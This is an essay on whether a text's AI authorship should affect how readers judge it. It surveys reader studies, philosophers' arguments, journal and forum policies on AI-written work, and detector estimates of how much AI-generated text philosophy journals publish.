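Abel and Johnson asked the people who said they would pay more for human writing to explain why. The most common reason, given by 81%, was that human writing is more meaningful, but 64% said they cared about the livelihoods of human writers and about a third had ethical or environmental objections to AI. Someone can worry about writers' incomes without thinking the story is bad or careless. Raj, Berg and Seamans found the most support for authenticity as an explanation, since readers thought the AI texts were less authentic.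 Readers gave equally low ratings when told that a person had written the story with an AI tool, even though that person might have worked on it for weeks. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, a meta-analysis, found a similar bias with pictures. Believing AI made an image had a small negative effect on how much people liked it and a moderate one on how much meaning they saw in it.

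A better experiment would vary the author and the effort separately. Researchers could attribute the same story to a novelist who wrote it in ten minutes, a novelist who spent a month on it, a program that produced it on the first attempt, or a program whose drafts an editor revised for a month. If readers penalized only haste, they would rate the novelist's ten-minute story as low as the program's first attempt.

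Effort seems most likely to matter in personal messages. In *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, Molnar describes a 2026 study with Jiaqi Zhu in which more than 1,300 Americans read AI-generated messages, including an apology. People who knew that a program had written the messages judged them more harshly, but most of those who weren't told did not suspect it. Someone who discovers that a friend's apology took ten seconds has learned something about the friend, and can be hurt by it without disliking AI. An argument for letting colleges pay their athletes is just as strong if it took ten seconds to write, which may be why AI labels lower ratings more reliably than they make arguments less persuasive.

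## Whether the writer's mind should count in judging a text

Readers rate a story lower when they think a program wrote it, even if the words are the same. Some people think this is a mistake. Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, bans comments that a program has written or edited. In *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN*, one user argued that the ban commits the genetic fallacy, the error of judging an argument by its source instead of its merit, because an insightful comment is just as insightful if a program helped to write it.

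Probability theory has a term for the idea behind this objection. One fact screens off another if, once somebody knows the first, the second tells them nothing more about the question in hand. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but a forecaster who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more from the barometer. If a text screens off its author in the same way, then

P(the text is good | its words and its author) = P(the text is good | its words)

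Judging a text by its source is a fallacy only when the reader could have settled the matter from the text. A reader who has put the three inputs into Claude's map and got the same output each time knows that the Jacobian conjecture is false, and finding out who discovered the map adds nothing. But a walker who reads "The bridge is closed" cannot tell from the words alone whether it is true, and is right to trust a warden's notice more than a prankster's.

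The equation also doesn't define "good." A reader may want to know whether a text is true or valid, whether it is worth reading before anyone has checked it, what it shows about the person who signed it, or whether that person presented it honestly. The words might answer one of these questions but not the others.

### A proof, a literature review, a memoir and a condolence letter

When a person signs something a program wrote, readers may object that the signer did not write it, or that nothing with a mind did. We can tell these objections apart by supposing that a human ghostwriter had written the same words. If an objection would be just as strong in that case, it does not depend on whether machines think.

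A proof is valid if each step follows from earlier ones, whoever wrote it. The philosopher Matthew Braham, replying to an argument against reading AI-written philosophy, asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be worth reading if an AI had found it. The question stopped being hypothetical in November 2026, when an Anthropic employee announced a proof made with Claude's help. Until a long proof has passed a proof checker, though, a mathematician needs some reason to work through it for a month, such as the record of whoever produced it. A teacher marking homework wants to know whether the student can prove things, and a proof by a program or another person is no evidence of that.

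A literature review is accurate if the papers exist and support what the review attributes to them. Anyone could check this, but people read reviews to avoid reading the papers, so they mostly rely on whoever wrote the review. The Prindle Post (2026) describes a dispute in bioethics in which Ognjen Arandjelović accused an article in another journal of "citation fiction" and proposed that editors screen references. Programs are known to invent references, so readers have good reason to be wary of a review written by one. They would have the same reason to be wary of a research assistant with that record. A program that made fewer mistakes than the average doctoral student would deserve more trust, even if it understood nothing.

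The truth of a memoir depends on somebody's life. "I was eleven when my father left" is false if it happened to no one. A ghostwriter can write a true memoir by interviewing the subject, and a program can write one from the subject's recollections. Whether a program thinks matters directly only when it writes about itself. If a chatbot writes that it dreads being switched off, the sentence is true only if it feels dread, so nobody can judge the text without taking a view on the chatbot's mind.

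A condolence letter is mostly about the sender. "I keep thinking of your mother's laugh" is true if the sender does keep thinking of it, no matter who wrote the sentence. But the recipient also values the letter as a sign that a friend took the trouble to write it. The philosopher Patrick Lin notes that people can feel disrespected by AI writing, most clearly in personal messages such as eulogies. The recipient would feel much the same on learning that the friend's secretary had written the letter, even though the secretary has a mind.

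Whether someone who signs a machine-written text is honest depends on what they lead the reader to believe. If programs do think, passing off their work as one's own is, if anything, worse, because the signer also takes credit from another mind.

| | Is it true or valid? | Is it worth reading unchecked? | What does it show about the signer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Depends on its steps | Yes, if a proof checker has passed it or the prover has a good record | Whether the signer can prove things, if the proof is theirs |
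| Literature review | Depends on the papers it describes | Depends on the writer's record of accuracy | Whether the signer knows the field, if they did the reading |
| Memoir | Depends on what the narrator lived through | Usually only if somebody lived it | A great deal |
| Condolence letter | Depends on whether the sender feels it | The recipient will read it anyway | Nearly everything the recipient cares about |

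### Evidence about the evidence

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel accepts much of the screening-off claim but still favours human authors. According to Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, he grants that a sound argument is sound wherever it comes from. But he argues that readers have limited time and expertise, so they need evidence of how good an argument is likely to be before they work through it. Knowing that a human expert wrote it provides such evidence, as does a journal's reputation. Schwitzgebel therefore asks people not to send him AI-written emails about philosophy, and thinks that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions.

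The philosopher Dale Miller replied that journals need this evidence less than Schwitzgebel supposes. Knowing that a competent philosopher wrote a paper helps Miller decide whether to read it when he finds it on the internet. But he thinks publication in the journal *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that the author hardly matters. A commenter using the name Grumpy Logician answered that published papers vary dramatically in quality, even in some top journals, so it still helps to know who wrote one.

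An example with invented numbers shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose that 40% of papers by experts and 10% of papers by programs are worth reading. Suppose also that all referees accept 90% of the worthwhile papers, but that strict referees accept 1% of the others and lax referees accept 30%.

| | Worth reading before review | Worth reading after strict review | Worth reading after lax review |
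|---|---|---|---|
| Papers by experts | 40% | 98% | 67% |
| Papers by programs | 10% | 91% | 25% |

Of 100 papers by programs, strict referees accept 9 good ones and about 1 bad one, while lax referees accept 9 good ones and 27 bad ones. So Miller is right if refereeing is strict, and Grumpy Logician is right if it is lax. With a proof checker that lets through no bad proofs, the share of accepted papers that are good would be 100% in both rows. Once we had the text and its certificate, knowing who wrote it would not help us judge whether the paper is good.

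The argument weakens as programs write better papers. If 40 in every 100 papers by programs were worth reading, the two rows would be identical, and knowing who wrote a paper would not help a reader decide whether to read it. If 60 were, readers would have reason to leave human-written papers until later. Schwitzgebel's premise is that "Human experts think differently and better than LLMs". One commenter challenged both parts of that claim, and it is harder to defend for mathematics now than when Schwitzgebel wrote it in July 2026, though it is probably still true in philosophy. The argument requires experts to write better than programs, but it doesn't require programs to have no thoughts at all.

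Part of Schwitzgebel's argument would still hold if models improved. He holds that approving a sentence is different from composing it. People easily let an approximate word stand once it is on the page, and experts do not know everything that guides their choice of words. A person may therefore sincerely sign a paragraph that does not quite express what they think. This matters more in some fields than in others. A draft policy for graduate students at the University of Pittsburgh, reproduced in Weinberg's *Pitt HPS's AI Policy* (2026), states that in philosophy "ideas are cheap, and implementation is what matters". A formal proof loses nothing when a person approves it instead of composing it, because the proof checker determines exactly what it proves.

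One commenter found a passage by Claude hard to follow and had no confidence that it made sense, or that trying to understand it would be worthwhile. The commenter realised that they had always assumed a difficult passage by a human author would turn out to be coherent. Another commenter agreed, saying that a human author "must've meant something by it". Readers need difficult passages of this kind to be usually worth studying, though the second comment sounds like an appeal to Grice's intentions. They have good reason to expect this of human writing in some journals but no longer in others, and they could come to have good reason to expect it of a program too.

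### Communication or exposure to correction

Daniel Kodsi defends writing with AI on the grounds that writing exists to communicate, so what matters first is whether a text is true, useful, illuminating or worth reading. *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* quotes his argument that writers have always relied on teachers, editors, dictionaries, style guides and stock phrases, and that AI "is simply another such support". Kodsi allows that some writing is fundamentally self-expression, but thinks there is little of it.

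Thomas Basbøll, the writing teacher who answered him, thinks all academic writing is an exception. Kodsi replied that academic writing also exists to put claims into circulation and that "What matters is the research, not the researcher." He argued that research assistants, editors and reviewers already shape published papers, and nobody thinks this makes the papers invalid. Basbøll answered that good ideas circulate anyway, through talks, working papers and emails, but journals exist so that qualified people can see how a researcher reached a result and can correct the researcher as well as the result. He added that Kodsi's examples are not reassuring, since in many recent scandals over faulty research, researchers have blamed errors on their assistants and co-authors.

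Basbøll also says that writing paragraphs that state and defend claims connects a scholar's beliefs to one another, so that the scholar can change one belief when a critic refutes it and keep the rest. If so, someone who has only approved a program's paragraphs would be less prepared for criticism, even if every claim in them is true.

This is a good reason for scholars to do their own writing, though Basbøll supports it from experience rather than measurements. People can also prepare for criticism in other ways. A researcher who argued with a program for a month, checked each step and rewrote the weak ones might answer questions better than a co-author who wrote one paragraph and skimmed the rest. As in the ghostwriter comparison, a scholar who signed a brilliant colleague's paragraphs would be just as poorly prepared as one who signed a program's, so Basbøll's reason concerns the scholar's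 mind and not the program's.

His reason also does not apply to all communication. A bus timetable does not expose anybody's thinking to correction, and Kodsi seems right that nobody should care who drafted it. The two disagree mainly about how much writing is like a timetable in this respect.

In *Why I Refuse to Read the Paper David Gunkel "Co-Authored" with ChatGPT* (Inframethodology), Basbøll applied his view to the paper "Prompted by me. Generated by ChatGPT". He refused to read it and urged other academics to do the same, because he thought the note on how it was made amounted to giving up responsibility for the text. The paper disclosed its origin, so he could not complain of dishonesty. Readers who know where a text came from may still want somebody to answer for it.

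### What a human assistant may do

The philosopher Kyle van Oosterum has proposed a principle that doesn't depend on any theory of machine minds. Roughly, a writer may have a language model do whatever the writer may ask a person to do, and nothing that would be wrong to ask of a person. Weinberg (2026), in *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?*, restates this for professional writing as the condition that having an AI do a task is permissible if and only if having a human do it is.

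Van Oosterum concludes that writers may use a model to transcribe interviews, raise objections to a thesis, suggest cuts or check facts, since a human assistant may do all of these. By the same reasoning, writers may not have a model write an article and then take the credit, since that would be wrong with a human ghostwriter. Writers remain responsible for errors in every case, because they cannot blame human assistants for errors either.

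The principle works well for the four texts. A company director may have an assistant draft condolences to a client, but should not have one write to a bereaved sister, and the same is true if a program does the writing. The principle also makes sense of a harsh-looking rule in the Pittsburgh draft, under which "this was caused by AI" makes a scholarly failing worse. Relying on a human assistant widely known to invent references would also be worse than an honest mistake.

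The principle is weaker on volume. Weinberg argues that differences in what people and programs can do are beside the point, since the principle is about what is permitted. But a permission can have different effects when the permitted act takes almost no effort. A council that lets people gather fallen branches by hand may reasonably forbid them to send in a machine. A person with one assistant might submit a mediocre paper every few months, while a person with a program can submit one every hour. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg 2026) notes that some philosophy journals have had a flood of AI-generated submissions. Lin makes the same complaint about online discussion, where someone with a program can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. Lin therefore suggests that, as a practical way to reduce their reading, people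 skip anything that used AI. This is a rule for managing time, and it will sometimes mean missing something good.

Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher, has encountered the problem as a referee. In a comment on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), Easwaran wrote that such papers often contain an interesting idea that somebody ought to write a good paper about, but that about half of them seem to argue that an AI cannot be a testifier or a knower.

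### The experiment at Philosophy & Public Affairs

In July 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article that Claude had mostly written. Its listed author is Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compared his role to that of a supervisor who keeps tight control over a doctoral student's paper, as happens in some fields. He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors, edited some of the writing and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest.

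The journal knew this when it accepted the article. The acknowledgments at the end mention Claude, and Goldstein included a report on how the two had worked. According to the Swedish opinion piece *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* (Svensson, 2026), editor-in-chief Jason Brennan said the journal did not list Claude as a co-author because its publisher, Wiley, does not allow AI authors.

Van Oosterum's principle gives an awkward result here. In the fields Goldstein had in mind, a doctoral student who wrote most of a paper would normally be listed as an author, often the first. Treating Claude as a human assistant would therefore mean giving it more credit than an acknowledgment, and the publisher forbids that because Claude is not human. Goldstein took credit for no more than he had disclosed, but a reader who saw only the author line would have got the wrong impression.

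Goldstein explained why he works this way: "My goal is to discover new, important truths." He believes that using AI well helps people find more of them. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, reports that the journal published the article to start a debate about scholarship. Brennan said it was reasonable to ask whether journals should require more prominent disclosure, and that the arguments in the comments might shape the journal's policy.

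The article started a debate, and Svensson counted more than 340 comments on Goldstein's account. Some philosophers agreed that if philosophy aims at truth and AI helps to find it, philosophers should use more AI. Others were furious. Critics also called the article wordy and clumsy, though Svensson thought this was not a new problem in philosophy.

By August 24, the journal had decided to prohibit AI-authored content. According to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, associate editor Seth Lazar argued that journals spread new knowledge and also identify and credential talented researchers. Since there are many other ways to share knowledge but few ways to credential researchers, he concluded that journals should protect their role in credentialing.

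This argument concerns what a publication shows about the person who signed it, so it would be just as strong if Claude could think and had written an excellent article. Hiring committees count publications, and an article written mostly by a program gives them little evidence of whether its signer can write another. A journal that sees itself as certifying people therefore has a good reason to exclude such articles, just as a driving examiner has a good reason to insist that the candidate drive.

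The claim that knowledge has plenty of other outlets is weaker. If AI-written work goes to preprint servers instead, readers lose the referees' verdict, which Schwitzgebel's argument suggests they need most for papers of unknown quality. Goldstein's paper was not anonymous or deceptive, so the journal could have printed Claude's role under the title, where a hiring committee would see it. That would have protected the credential without removing the article. An editor could answer that journals publish a limited number of papers, and that each one by a program takes a place from a young philosopher.

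Lazar also seems to disagree with Goldstein about what philosophy is for. In October he launched a yearly conference and volume on the philosophy of AI. Weinberg (2026), in *New*, quotes him as saying that they are based on the view that philosophical progress is "more than just the accumulation of true claims". Lazar thought meeting in person mattered more now that AI systems can produce a superficially plausible philosophy paper in one attempt.

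### What the rules rest on

Other journals and forums have written rules of their own, and their stated reasons differ more than the rules do.

The editors of *Ethics* announced an AI policy in December 2025. According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, the main reason for it is responsibility. Authors must answer for their assertions, arguments and sources, and AI tools cannot, so an AI tool cannot be an author or co-author. Contributors may use AI-generated content if they disclose it, but presenting it as their own is plagiarism. They may also have to trace an idea back beyond the program. The editors compare crediting ChatGPT to crediting a colleague who told you about something John Rawls wrote, instead of crediting Rawls. The philosopher Douglas Portmore, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in the comments that having a program reword one's own awkward sentence is no more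 plagiarism than using a thesaurus.

Almost all of this treatment of the program is consistent with van Oosterum's principle. The rule that AI tools cannot be authors does not depend on their lacking thoughts, since it would also exclude a thinking machine that nobody could sue, dismiss or shame. The editors add that they value human creativity, and so prefer work whose ideas originate with the author. This counts equally against an idea borrowed from another philosopher, though it sounds like a preference for humans.

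In the comments, Martin Peterson raised the difficult case of a paper on an urgent moral problem whose central argument is so complex that only an AI could check it. *Ethics* would refuse the paper if the philosopher listed the AI as a co-author. It seems the philosopher could satisfy the policy by disclosing the AI's help without calling it an author, but only if they could take responsibility for an argument that no human can follow. It is not obvious that anyone could do more than vouch for the checking method.

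The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* is much stricter. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (October 2026) strongly discourages using AI to generate arguments, examples or summaries of other people's work, and even to make a text more readable. The more an author has relied on AI in these ways, the more likely the editors are to reject the paper without sending it to referees. Contributors must declare every use in a statement directly after the abstract, and in complex cases must give the tools, the dates and the exact wording of their prompts. The journal may retract a paper whose author concealed AI use. It is more lenient about preliminary reading lists, code for formal models and research on AI itself.

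The editors call the policy precautionary, because they think a rule that is too strict is less risky than one that is too loose while opinion is unsettled. They also base it on a view of philosophy as "conducted by persons, for persons", with the aim of cultivating understanding and not just generating truths. Of the reasons given for these rules, this one comes closest to requiring that the producer have a mind. The editors use it to state what their journal is for, which they are entitled to do. If they used it to show that programs cannot do philosophy, the word "persons" would make the argument circular. Their stated aim is still open to question, because a reader can come to understand something from a text that nobody understood when a program wrote it, as Moshkovitz hoped to do with OpenAI's proof.

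LessWrong, the forum where TsviBT's essay on testimony appeared, has changed both its rule on AI writing and its reasons for it. Its first policy asked writers who used AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and to include only what they had verified and understood. They also had to avoid an AI assistant's typical style, which in practice made the policy nearly a ban. Under the newer rule, writers must put text that a program wrote or substantially edited in a marked block that names the model. Code, lightly edited text, and ideas that a writer developed with a program's help need no block.

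The moderators at LessWrong drew on TsviBT's argument that readers want the mental states behind the words, but wrote that nobody needs to be confident that models lack those states: "It is merely sufficient that someone else produced the text." In their view, a writer who is asked why they are so sure of a claim should not have to reply that the sentence came from somewhere else and is too strong. One moderator disagreed about the reason and cared less about false first-person statements than about an implied promise that each sentence is worth the reader's time.

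The researcher Neel Nanda objected that the rule seemed to cover several of his widely read posts. He often dictates a draft, has Google's Gemini tidy it in his own style, and then edits the result. The moderators answered that his posts were fine and that the forum's detector had scored them 0.0. But when Nanda proposed letting authors certify that they stood behind a text as if they had written it, one moderator refused to rely on this, having found that people, including experienced users, were surprisingly bad at judging whether they did. This somewhat supports Schwitzgebel's worry about passive approval.

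The Hacker News guidelines tell users "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments" because the site "is for conversation between humans". The written rule dates from March 11, 2026, according to AIToolly (2026), but the moderator dang had already written that the site never allowed generated comments, even before ChatGPT. The stated reason concerns whom the site is for and implies nothing about machines' abilities. *On the Use of AI in Comments* gives a fuller version of this reason, describing discussion on Daily Nous as a social activity in which people expect their interlocutors to be persons using their own words.

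So the user who called the Hacker News ban a genetic fallacy was attacking an argument that the site had not made. The user's better objection was that people already use spell-checkers and ask friends to proofread their comments, so a ban on *any* AI editing sets a sharp cutoff where the amount of help varies by degree. LessWrong and Portmore both put the cutoff later, at the point where the words or ideas stop being the writer's, which is fairer but harder to enforce.

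| | Machines not thinking | Responsibility | Trust between writer and reader | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethics* | No | Yes, the main reason | Yes, over credit | Not mentioned |
| *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* | Perhaps, in "by persons, for persons" | Yes | Yes, through full declarations | Not mentioned |
| LessWrong | No, the moderators set this aside | Yes | Yes, the main reason | Partly, because of low-quality posts by new users |
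| Hacker News | No | Not mentioned | Yes, readers expect a human | Not mentioned |

A rule based on responsibility can admit a program's work if a person answers for it. Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell's competition for AI-written philosophy has such a rule, quoted in Weinberg's *A Request from an AI* (2026). Every entry must have a human custodian who gives a real name and email address but need not count as the philosophical author. On October 1, 2026, an AI agent calling itself Clips asked Weinberg for help because it had written an essay of about 2,300 words and this rule kept it from entering.

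### How much machine-written philosophy journals already publish

These rules have little effect if nobody can tell who follows them. The philosopher Eli Alshanetsky, who agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's own words, warned that without a public way to verify authorship, a ban would rest on honour pledges and editors' hunches, and would most benefit authors whom editors already trust. Disclosure alone does not work well. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument cited a study by He and Bu in which only 76 of about 75,000 papers disclosed any AI assistance. The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for people in the effective altruism movement, dropped self-disclosure in July after some users disclosed uses that did not matter and others posted low-effort machine text with a note claiming substantial editing. The forum now labels posts automatically with a detector called Pangram.

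Detectors have improved enough for Max Noichl of Utrecht University to estimate how much AI-generated text philosophy journals publish. *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (Noichl, 2026) applies an open-source detector, MELD, to nearly 12,000 papers from 2021 to 2026. MELD turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers and compares it with stored examples of human and AI writing. Noichl chose the score needed to flag a paper so that MELD wrongly flagged 1% of the papers from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which came out before ChatGPT existed. He estimated that about 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, and found that the share is rising.

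A 1% error rate makes little difference to this total. MELD's developers report that at this setting it catches 99.7% of AI texts in their own tests. If 12% of papers score above the bar, the true share is then

(0.12 − 0.01) / (0.997 − 0.01) ≈ 11%

The detector may miss more text from the newest models, in which case the true share is higher. The larger uncertainty is what "AI assistance" covers. Noichl counted any text that seemed to have come from a model or passed through one, so a paper written in German and translated with a program could count along with one that Claude wrote from a single prompt. The term "AI-generated" in the title of his post therefore overstates his result. As Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today’s Philosophy Journals?* (2026) notes, the figure also varies with the detector and the threshold.

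Law reviews offer a rough comparison. According to Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used to write (some or all of)* (2026), Julian Nyarko ran 273 articles from top law reviews in 2025 through Pangram and found signs of AI in 9 of them (3.3%). Pangram attributed more than 5% of the words to AI in 5 of those articles. The lower rate may reflect the earlier year, the stricter detector or the field.

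An error rate that is harmless in a survey can be serious for an individual. By the same arithmetic, about one in fourteen of the papers that Noichl's method flags would have been written without AI. An editor who used his setting on 1,000 such submissions would wrongly suspect about ten authors. Pangram's makers report a false positive rate of one in 10,000, which would make such mistakes rare, but Pangram would have charged Noichl about five dollars per paper. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* also forbids its referees and editors to upload manuscripts to Pangram, to protect authors' confidentiality, so it has to rely largely on declarations and the threat of retraction.

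Language models could soon make enforcement easier, but human authors could lose their anonymity. Weinberg (2026) reports in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* that Claude Fable 5.2 can often tell from a single text whether a person wrote it and, if so, who. In one test, it identified who wrote 56% of the private peer reviews. Philosophy journals keep referees' names from authors, and often authors' names from referees, so that people judge arguments without regard to who made them. An editor who uses a model to check whether a human wrote a paper may now also learn the author's identity.
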